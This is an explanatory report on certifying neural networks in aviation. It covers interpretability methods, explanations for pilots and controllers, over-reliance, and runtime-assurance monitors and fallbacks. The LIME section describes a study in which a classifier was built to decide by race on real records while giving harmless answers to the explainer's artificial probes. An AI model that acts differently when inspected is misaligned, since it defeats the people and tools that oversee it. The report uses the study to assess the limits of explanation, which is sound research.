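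The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps from the same kind of network and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A concept test is therefore the better tool for an engineer with a specific suspicion, but someone has to name the concept first. The test could confirm that a model depends on approach lights, but it would not reveal a dependence on wet asphalt unless an engineer had thought to collect pictures of it. In the 2022 study with planted clues, concept tests had the same weakness as saliency maps when the clue was unknown.

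### Simpler surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), builds a surrogate for one output at a time. It divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum:

output ≈ constant + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

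Here z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If the patch with the approach lights gets a weight of 0.4 and the patch with the runway threshold gets 0.1, the network's confidence depended more on the lights in that image.

To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to text classifiers that used at most 10 words for any decision, so the correct explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted this classifier after seeing 10 of its predictions, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

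This is the clearest evidence that explanations can help people find unintended behaviour, but it was an easy case. Snow is visible and fills a definite part of the picture, there was only one fault to find, and the test set already included a husky in snow that the classifier got wrong.

LIME's surrogate partly describes how the network handles images it will never receive, which weakens it as safety evidence. An image with grey rectangles over parts of the runway, for example, is far outside any operational design domain. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness by building a classifier that decided entirely by race on real records but gave harmless answers on the artificial records that LIME generates. LIME's explanations then usually ranked an irrelevant feature first. Few avionics companies would do this deliberately, but a network could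 also behave differently on real and artificial images by accident.

Engineers can also build one surrogate for the whole network, such as a decision tree. The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. At 99% fidelity, a detector that processes 36,000 images an hour would disagree with its surrogate 360 times an hour, perhaps in the cases that matter most. The decision trees that researchers tried for ACAS Xu were inaccurate even at 100 megabytes, which is too large for anyone to read.

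If a surrogate were small enough to read and agreed with the network everywhere that matters, the manufacturer could install the surrogate instead. This is often the right choice for systems with a few numerical inputs.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should build readable models in the first place. A system with few inputs could use a short set of rules. An image system could use a concept bottleneck, in which a network estimates quantities that people have named and a simple formula then calculates the answer from those alone.

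The runway detector already works partly like this, because ordinary geometry converts the corners into a sideways offset. Engineers could extend the interpretable part by having the network output the left edge line, the right edge line and the threshold, then calculating the corners from where these lines meet. Each line could have its own requirement, such as a maximum error of one pixel, and its own tests. If a corner were wrong, an investigator could identify which line caused the error. This restores some traceability, although the step from pixels to lines is as hard to interpret as before.

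Concept bottleneck models can be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that the two were about equally accurate at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. People could also improve the model's final answer by correcting a concept it had predicted wrongly.

A named quantity may carry more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their network output only two scores, for whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second model used these scores to decide whether digits were odd or even, and was tested only on other digits. The scores should have been useless for this, but the second model was right about 69% of the time because small differences between low scores revealed which digit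 it was.

A runway detector's scores could carry hidden information in the same way. If its "threshold visible" score were 0.91 with approach lights and 0.94 without them, later calculations could depend on the lights even though no named quantity represents them. Rounding the score to yes or no would remove most of the hidden information but would usually reduce accuracy. Line positions are safer when a fixed geometric formula processes them, because the formula has not been trained to exploit tiny differences.

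### Mechanistic analysis of internal features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculation a network performs. In a runway detector, they would look for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that respond to something recognisable, such as a bright line sloping to the right. They would follow the weights to find which later neurons use that information, and check each step by changing the neurons' values.

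Researchers have worked out how at least one very small network computes its answers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, using five main frequencies. Removing any one of the five made the answers much worse, while removing all the others made them better. This is strong evidence for their account because it predicted how changes to the network would affect its answers.

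Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different method for the same addition task. An explanation of one version of a detector may therefore be wrong for the next, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

Most recent interpretability research concerns language models, which are thousands of times larger than avionics networks and have proved difficult to explain completely. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained additional networks to find "features", combinations of neurons with a single meaning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, features that seemed to have precise meanings turned out to be vague, and different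 teams that mapped the same model got different results. Such inconsistency would make these explanations hard for a regulator to accept.

Two leading groups have since changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. Lindsey gives mainly practical reasons: newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have behaved in unwanted ways that need investigation. The team now puts more effort into monitoring models and finding the causes of such behaviour, which is closer to accident investigation than to traceability.

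Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a set of internal values in a sentence and another to reconstruct the values from that sentence. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers confirm important findings by independent methods. Both models start as copies of the language model under study, so the technique cannot be applied in this form to a runway detector, which does not generate text.

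In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American startup, argued that much of the apparent disorder in neural networks came from poor tools. For instance, an image-model neuron that responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars was responding to pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata judged about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

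A sample of 500 gives a margin of about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the improvement. The definition of success matters more than sampling error. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's test for a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that even a neuron with a clear meaning can play an unexpected part in combination with others. This is the main difficulty for certification, since unintended behaviour usually comes from a combination of neurons.

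### What carries over to small avionics networks

An ACAS Xu prototype network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights and biases, so a team could examine every neuron. Its inputs are distances, speeds and angles, which engineers already understand. They can plot how each neuron responds to these inputs or use NASA's Prophecy tool to look for rules in the network's behavior.

Even a small network may not have an explanation that people can understand. The ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce a table of scores, and a neuron deep inside one may represent a mixture of distance, angle and speed that pilots and engineers have no word for. The addition network was easier to explain because mathematicians already understood the method it used.

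In camera networks, by contrast, the neurons nearest the input often respond to edges and corners, which people recognise easily, but the network may have millions of weights and no list of valid inputs. Results from large models are a reasonable guide here. Researchers can explain many parts of those models but cannot yet show that the unexplained parts are harmless.

The tests of faithfulness carry over most easily. Randomising the weights, planting a false clue and changing a supposed cause all work on networks of any size and cost much less than a flight trial.

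### Does certification need interpretability?

Bello and colleagues list "What drives the system's decisions?" among three questions that any safety-critical system must answer, along with whether it is suitable and whether it is robust. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical uses because engineers cannot fully limit its behaviour, and that better interpretability would help them bound the possible errors. The case for making it a condition of approval goes roughly like this:

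1. A manufacturer must show that a system does nothing unsafe, as well as that it does its job.
2. Tests and proofs cover only the conditions and properties that somebody thought of.
3. A trained network may behave dangerously in a way that nobody thought of.
4. Only an understanding of its inner workings can reveal such behaviour before an accident does.

Few people in aviation would dispute the duty to look for unsafe behaviour, although the required confidence depends on the assurance level. There is also good evidence that networks learn behaviour nobody specified. For example, the MLEAP Consortium's classifier appears to divide craters by viewing angle.

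Tests and proofs can both cover faults whose causes nobody imagined. A test on 3,000 independent landings, drawn at random from real operations, would probably reveal a fault that causes a failure in one landing out of a thousand. Random sampling fails only when the fault is rare or the sample leaves out some real conditions. If a verifier proves that an ACAS Xu network never gives a certain advisory within a range of distances, speeds and angles, no hidden mechanism can make the network give it within that range.

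Supporters of interpretability face a difficulty because the networks people have the best chance of understanding, small ones with a few meaningful inputs, are also the ones engineers can verify without understanding them. Understanding the mechanism would be most valuable for camera networks, where proofs cover little and tests miss rare faults, but nobody can yet fully explain how those networks work.

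The last step of the argument is the weakest. Engineers have other ways to look for unexpected failures, such as adaptive stress testing and trials in service, and they can limit the damage with independent systems. Current explanation methods also have a poor record of finding such failures. They helped people notice snow behind a wolf, but in the 2022 study they were ineffective for clues that nobody knew to look for.

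Opponents add that a bad explanation can be worse than none. An engineer who sees a saliency map that sharply highlights the runway's edges may stop testing whether the model depends on the lights. People who judged the caption experiment from saliency maps were often confident and wrong. Supporters can reply that test results also mislead people, as when an average hides a failure in low sun, yet nobody gives up testing because of this. The reply is fair, but it implies that explanations need the same kind of checking as tests.

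EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but considers explanations impractical unless learning assurance has first established confidence in the model's performance. In its September 2026 conference paper, the agency asks for a level of explanation that is ["fit for the safety and operational context"]. A modest function could therefore be approved without a full explanation of its network.

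On the present evidence, engineers should use explanations to search for faults and investigate failures, because they can check each suspicion by experiment and a false one does little harm. But a manufacturer should not get credit for the absence of faults merely because its explanations revealed none. If an applicant wants such credit, the regulator could ask for a blind trial of the explanation method on detectors of the same design with planted faults, and for the number of faults it missed.

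## Explanations for pilots and controllers

Pilots and controllers usually have to accept or reject an AI's advice using only what is on the screen, without the time an engineer has to test an explanation. EASA calls information for these users operational explainability and sets separate objectives for it. Supporters hope that good explanations will help people catch the system's mistakes, so that a manufacturer could count the person as a safeguard in its safety argument. Experiments with pilots and controllers have so far provided little evidence that explanations help in this way.

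### Seconds or minutes to decide

A collision alert leaves a pilot almost no time to read an explanation. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at about 460 metres per second, so they would be 4.6 kilometres closer together after the ten seconds a pilot might spend reading 40 words. Current systems usually order a climb or descent no more than about 35 seconds before the closest approach. At that moment the pilot needs to know whether to climb or descend, and how steeply.

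In a time-critical situation, pilots and controllers have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system works. EASA calls this latent explainability. The agency sees no need for a real-time explanation in such a situation, and no benefit from one. The crew can read the explanation afterwards.

A pilot whose destination has closed may have several minutes to choose another airport, which is enough time to compare runway length, weather and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The pilot also needs to know which criteria the system used. If a passenger is seriously ill, a recommendation based only on fuel and runways could lead to an airport far from any hospital. A list of the criteria would make it easy to see that hospital access was left out.

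Controllers often fall between these cases. They may have a minute or two to separate a pair of aircraft, but reading about one conflict takes attention away from the other aircraft in their sector.

### EASA's requirements for each level of AI

Under EASA's 2024 guidance, applicants first decide what explanation, if any, the user needs for each output that matters to the task (EXP-10). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and let the user judge whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). It might include the system's goal, the weight it gave to each factor, or the source of its data. The source matters because two pilots looking at different weather reports may disagree about the same airport.

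Applicants also define how much detail explanations give (EXP-13) and when they appear (EXP-15), and let users ask for more (EXP-16). Short-term actions generally need an explanation in advance. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies.

EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may want more. This plausibly describes what users prefer, but it could be a poor design rule, because people who already trust a system are the most likely to miss its errors.

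Explanations must also be valid (EXP-17), but the guidance proposes no method for showing that they are. Training must include procedures for when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its operational design domain (EXP-18), and users must be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). A pilot can act on a warning such as "low sun, runway position unreliable" without understanding the network.

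The need for explanation changes with the AI level:

| AI level | What the user needs | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond existing cockpit or workstation design rules | A display that points out other aircraft |
| 1B | Enough information to decide whether to use the advice | A suggested diversion airport |
| 2A | Feedback on what the system has decided or done | Automatic configuration for an approach |
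| 2B | Explanations that let the person and the AI discuss and adjust a shared plan | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Enough information to override the system when necessary | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | Nothing during operation, because there is no user | A fully autonomous flight |

Level 3A is the hardest case for explanation. A person who is not watching continuously must find out which aircraft raised the alert, where it is and what it is doing before an explanation of its last decision can help. EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A role that gives one supervisor ten drones and 20 seconds to respond is probably not realistic.

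If an independent system, rather than a person, supervises the AI, as in the proposal that mefby summarises, that system needs signals it can process, such as a confidence value. Written reasons would then be useful only to engineers and investigators.

### Two experiments with controllers

Two European research projects tested explanations for systems that suggest how to keep aircraft apart. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe one of them, MAHALO, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In that project, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that recommended a new heading for one of two converging aircraft.

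The researchers varied the advice in two ways. It matched either the controller's own habits, the habits of the group, or a mathematical optimum that ignored both. It also came with one of three amounts of explanation:

- a line showing the new heading
- the line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds
- the line, the diagram and a text that gave the intended separation

The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time, though responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. Controllers preferred different separations. When they saw more explanation, those whose preference was close to the optimised advice generally responded as well or better, while those who preferred a different distance tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with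 the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the second changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

This result is better for explanations than it looks, because the text showed controllers the intended separation and those who disliked it could correct it. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people make an informed decision and that better understanding need not increase acceptance. But the experiment tested preferences between solutions and did not show whether controllers would notice dangerous advice.

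*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) reports a study from the ARTIMATION project with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew their own. The proposed solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines candidate routes and keeps mostly the best ones. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

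| Display | "Easy to understand", easy / hard conflicts | "I understand why", easy / hard conflicts | Confidence when using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 4.56 / 3.89 | 4.33 / 3.44 | 2.89 |
| A heat map of safe and conflicting routes | 3.67 / 3.11 | 4.33 / 3.44 | 3.22 |
| A storyboard with alternatives and the latest safe moment to act | 3.56 / 3.11 | 4.22 / 3.44 | 3.11 |

The two explanations did not improve people's understanding of why the algorithm had chosen a solution, which was their main purpose. They also made no significant difference to trust. All 11 experts preferred the solution alone, mainly because it let them decide faster. Some participants warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen, and that reading the storyboard could distract them from other traffic.

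Familiarity may explain part of this preference, because the plain display resembled tools the experts already used and they had little training with the others. Participants thought the fuller explanations would suit training and planning, when there is more time. They also warned that controllers who trusted such a tool might carry out its suggestions without checking them. The experiment measured understanding and acceptance, so it could not test that risk.

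### Pilots choosing another airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose diversion airports in simulated emergencies. They compared four versions of a support system:

- one recommended up to three airports after an emergency began, and highlighted the criteria that each airport barely met or failed
- one gave no recommendations but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway
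- one did both
- one showed the same basic information without AI

The researchers expected recommendations to encourage pilots to work backwards from the AI's answer, looking for reasons to accept it. They found that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that pilots decided faster when the system combined hints with recommendations. Pilots also accepted the hints better than recommendations alone.

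The researchers also expected that pilots would rely less on wrong AI output with hints alone than with recommendations, but would decide more slowly. Their main findings concern reasoning, speed and acceptance, and do not establish that either kind of support helps pilots catch the AI's errors. The setting was more realistic than in most studies of AI advice, which give simple, artificial tasks to people without professional expertise.

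Companies are already developing products for this task. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, which organises information, compares options and identifies uncertainty for the crew. The name comes from a method that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Kairós wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning and stresses that the pilot makes the decision. A good test would be to give the software a wrong fuel figure and count how many crews notice.

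### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when doing so makes the outcome worse, and under-reliance means rejecting it when following it would help. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA is moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. The change is sensible because designers can measure and reduce over-reliance.

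Trust questionnaires cannot measure either problem, because high trust is appropriate in a system that is right. Researchers need to record a person's answer before and after seeing the AI's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this approach with people who monitor drones for cyberattacks. It relies on two measures, which in their usual form are:

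reliance on good advice = share of people who switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right

self-reliance = share of people who keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong

An explanation can help controllers make more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose controllers make 1,000 decisions and the AI is right in 950. The controllers are initially wrong in 100 of those 950, and an explanation raises the share in which they switch to the right answer from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 correct decisions. In the other 50 cases the AI is wrong, and the controllers are initially right in 40. If the explanation lowers the share in which they keep their answer from 80% to 65%, they make six fewer correct decisions in these cases. The net gain is 24 correct decisions.

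Zhang and colleagues review studies outside aviation in which explanations led people, including experts working in their own field, to trust an AI blindly. They also cite an experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but they doubt that its conditions are common in practice. Showing the AI's confidence has worked better, although a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but users dislike it, and a collision alert leaves no time for it.

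Under-reliance is also dangerous. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although their collision-avoidance system, which was conventional software, had ordered a climb. The other aircraft's system had ordered a descent, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The crew needed a clear rule, learned in advance, about which instruction to follow, and a paragraph of reasons on the display would have been little help.

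*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, followed up an earlier project in which controllers unknowingly received replays of their own past solutions and sometimes rejected them when they believed that automation had produced them. One possible reason is distrust of machines. Another is inconsistency, since most controllers in the MAHALO experiment varied their solutions when they met the same conflict again.

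### How much safety credit a person can carry

The value of a person as a safeguard depends on how often that person corrects bad advice and how often they replace good advice with something dangerous. Let q be the chance that the advice is dangerously wrong, c the chance that the person then catches the error and acts safely, and r the chance that the person replaces safe advice with a dangerous action. Then

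chance of a dangerous action = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)r

Suppose the AI gives dangerous advice one time in 1,000 and the person catches 90% of those cases. If the person never spoils good advice, the chance of a dangerous action falls to one in 10,000. But if the person also turns good advice into a dangerous action one time in 1,000, the chance is about 1.1 in 1,000, slightly worse than following the AI every time.

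An explanation should get credit only for improving c or r, and neither of the two controller experiments measured these. Measuring c is difficult because real errors should be rare. If the advice is wrong one time in 10,000 and a pilot receives it on 400 flights a year, that pilot will get wrong advice about once every 25 years. An experiment in which every tenth recommendation is wrong would keep participants unusually alert.

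A more realistic test would give each pilot a long run of good advice and then one unexpected error. To show with 95% confidence that pilots catch at least 90% of errors, 29 pilots would all have to catch theirs. To show that they catch at least 99%, 299 pilots would all have to do so. The larger test would be expensive, and it would still support only the claim that pilots reduce uncaught errors by a factor of 100, for the kinds of error it included.

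A pilot or controller may also be least likely to catch an error when the network fails. Low sun can dazzle the pilot and cause a runway detector to make errors at the same time. An explanation based on the same faulty image does not give the pilot an independent check.

EASA's summary of its cockpit design guidance states that the probability of crew errors is impossible to predict, so a manufacturer has no accepted value of c to use when calculating whether a system meets a target like 10⁻⁹. Conventional safety assessments can still take credit for crew action if the crew can recognise the problem and deal with it without exceptional skill, and the same principle could apply to AI.

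A person should therefore receive limited, unquantified credit for catching errors when they have enough time, an independent source of information and a safe alternative. The applicant should also have to show in realistic simulations that pilots or controllers catch unexpected errors. For a drift warning, a pilot who can see the runway meets the first three conditions, because they can look out of the window and abandon the landing. In cloud, the pilot loses that independent check, and an explanation on the display cannot replace it.

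On present evidence, an explanation should not receive certification credit by itself, and it should not justify a lower assurance level. If the pilot has no time to question a collision alert, the alert needs the same assurance as an automatic manoeuvre. For a diversion, showing the crew a fuel estimate they can compare with the aircraft's own gauges can do more for safety than describing how much weight the network gave to fuel.

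## Monitors and backups that limit what a network can do

Nobody can yet show that a camera network is free of dangerous errors, but engineers can try to stop those errors from endangering the aircraft. Runtime assurance means checking a component while it operates and taking control away from it when it becomes unsafe. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the network may still contain surprises, but the design around it keeps them from affecting safety. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

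1. A monitor detects every output that would make the aircraft unsafe.
2. It does so early enough for something else to take over.
3. A fallback can keep the aircraft safe from that moment on.
4. The monitor, the switch and the fallback are themselves trustworthy.
5. Therefore the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows however the network works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the network. This is a large advantage, because retraining otherwise makes the old test results useless. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the component it guards.

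### Simplex and the ASTM standard

The basic arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. A high-performance controller normally flies the aircraft, a simpler controller that engineers can verify serves as the backup, and a decision module switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that this limits a learned controller's authority but does not make that controller verifiable.

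The standards organisation ASTM International developed the idea into F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its writers had drones in mind, though it may also suit crewed aircraft. The untrusted part, called the complex function, can be a neural network, a commercial product without aviation paperwork, or even a human pilot. Four trusted components surround it:

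- The input manager checks incoming data, for instance by rejecting impossible values and comparing sensors.
- The safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour by the complex function or the whole aircraft.
- The recovery function is the fallback.
- The switch passes on the commands of whichever function the monitor selects.

Engineers set two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The monitor acts at an inner boundary, the trigger threshold, which leaves room for recovery.

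The standard also limits where the network may operate:

permitted conditions = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some fallback covers)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If a monitor works down to 50 feet but the fallback needs at least 100 feet, the network may fly the aircraft only at 100 feet or higher. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that engineers must fill any gap with another monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation there.

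### A switch-over in an F-16

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a runtime assurance system in regular service. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016, after the pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and the aircraft began to dive.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 feet | The dive begins |
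| 12,500 feet | The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radios the student to recover |
| 11,000 feet | A cockpit voice has just warned "altitude, altitude"; the instructor calls again |
| 9,000 feet | The instructor calls a third time; at about the same moment Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up |
| About 8,000 feet | The cockpit voice changes to "pull up" |
| Less than 3,000 feet above the ground | The aircraft has recovered |

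The fall from 17,000 to 8,000 feet took less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. At that rate, a half-second delay in the monitor or the switch would have added over 450 feet to the fall.

The rescue is good evidence for the design, but it provides little evidence about neural networks because the untrusted component was the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

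### Whether the monitor can recognise an unsafe output

Checking a flight path against the ground is comparatively easy. The monitor needs the aircraft's position and velocity, a stored terrain map and a model of the pull-up. Several times a second, it can calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and trigger the pull-up when the lowest point of that path comes too close to the terrain. Programmers can write the monitor as ordinary code and develop it under DO-178C.

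A runway detector is harder to check because the monitor must know independently where the runway should appear. Satellite navigation can supply this, but a camera is most useful when the satellite signal or ground equipment is missing. The satellite position may also be too rough. If it is wrong by ten metres, the monitor can detect that the network has found the wrong runway, but not that the corners are three pixels out, an error of less than four metres at 1.2 kilometres.

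The monitor can also be another vision system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* observes that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the monitor may need a network too. If developers train both networks on similar images, low sun or wet asphalt could mislead them at the same time.

Engineers can verify simple monitors, but these monitors perform poorly. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call this a major bottleneck. Runtime assurance normally forbids a monitor from using the network's outputs, but they let it use some of them under conditions that they prove preserve safety.

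Geometry allows a partial check without a second camera. The four corners of a runway give eight numbers, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six, so correct corners must satisfy two extra conditions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use this to adapt a method from satellite receivers:

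1. The network predicts each corner coordinate and a standard deviation σ, its estimate of the likely error.
2. The program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit all the corners.
3. From that position, it calculates where the corners should appear.
4. It adds up the disagreements, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.

score = sum of (predicted coordinate − recalculated coordinate)² / σ²

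If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and σ is correct, the score for a correct set of corners exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 would reject one good image in 1,000. At ten images a second, that is 36 false alarms an hour, so the system would also need a rule for ignoring isolated alarms.

On images from the LARD collection, the researchers' best network had an average error of half a pixel. They tested the monitor with a different network, which had an average error of 0.8 pixels and was a little overconfident. Increasing every σ by about 20% would correct this on the validation images. The researchers then simulated a fault by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres in every prediction, and the monitor's scores were clearly separate from the normal ones. They report no detection or false-alarm rate, and a 184-metre error is much easier to detect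 than a ten-metre one.

The method cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If every corner moves the same distance to the left, the result looks almost exactly like the view from an aircraft pointing slightly further right. A parallel runway of the same size would also pass. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors make a fault undetectable.

### Confidence and unfamiliar images

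A network's own confidence is a reliable guide only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Developers can establish this only for images like those they tested, and Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on others. Monitors therefore also look for unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues call this check an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data, because the guarantee applies only to data from the expected distribution.

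An unfamiliar image is not necessarily one that the network gets wrong. A detector may cope well with an unusually bright runway and fail on an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore separates three kinds of monitor and tests an example of each on the same runway detector:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD).
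- An appearance monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, disorder and amount of edge detail. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- An internal monitor records the values in the network's last layer during correct detections in training, groups them, and draws a box around each group. In operation, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

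The table gives the results on 2,212 synthetic images, as percentages of all the images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they only slightly lowered the error rate on the images they accepted. The detector was wrong on 18% of those images, which made up about 59% of the total, compared with 20% of all images when there was no monitor. The monitors caught errors on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The internal monitor was the most discriminating, since the detector was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected.

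A product would probably have better figures than these, because the researchers used a small detector, simple monitors and a strict definition of a correct answer. The operating-conditions monitor is also supposed to reject images from outside the ODD, even if the detector gets them right. Still, the researchers conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

The monitor's results on disturbed images depended heavily on the type of disturbance. With heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the appearance monitor rejected every answer, right or wrong. In medium fog, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors but rejected nearly 80% of the correct answers. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 39% of the images, and the monitor missed about 85% of those errors. A manufacturer that tested its monitor only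 with noise would get a very misleading impression of it.

### Whether the switch comes in time

A monitor must trigger before the aircraft breaks a limit, because an aircraft can be inside its limits and already unable to stay there. Suppose a landing aircraft must stay within 20 metres of the centreline and is drifting sideways at 3 metres per second. The monitor needs three bad readings, which take 0.3 seconds, and switching to the fallback takes another 0.2 seconds. The fallback then steers back with a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The aircraft moves another 6 metres outward before the drift stops, so the monitor must start counting bad readings no later than 14 metres from the centreline.

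drift before the fallback acts = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres

drift while the fallback stops it = 3² / (2 × 1) = 4.5 metres

The monitor must therefore act at 14 metres. If its own measurement can be wrong by 10 metres, it must act at 4 metres, and many ordinary landings would trigger it. Better sensors therefore support this premise as much as faster switches do. ASTM requires engineers to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and recommends that they prevent rapid switching back and forth.

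A monitor that acts early is more likely to take over unnecessarily. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls unnecessary or badly timed interventions "nuisances". Auto GCAS reduces them by waiting until a pilot would normally have pulled up already. It can wait this long because its terrain check is precise.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that some systems disrupt the flight by switching completely to a preset manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a less disruptive alternative that changes each command only as much as safety requires. For example, if an aircraft drifted left while landing, the system would steer it slightly to the right instead of abandoning the landing.

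### Whether the fallback is safe

Pulling up is a good response to terrain because it usually works and needs no knowledge of the runway. Abandoning a landing is also a standard manoeuvre, but the aircraft still has to land somewhere. If fog blocks the camera's view at the only airport within range, a second approach may be no safer than the first.

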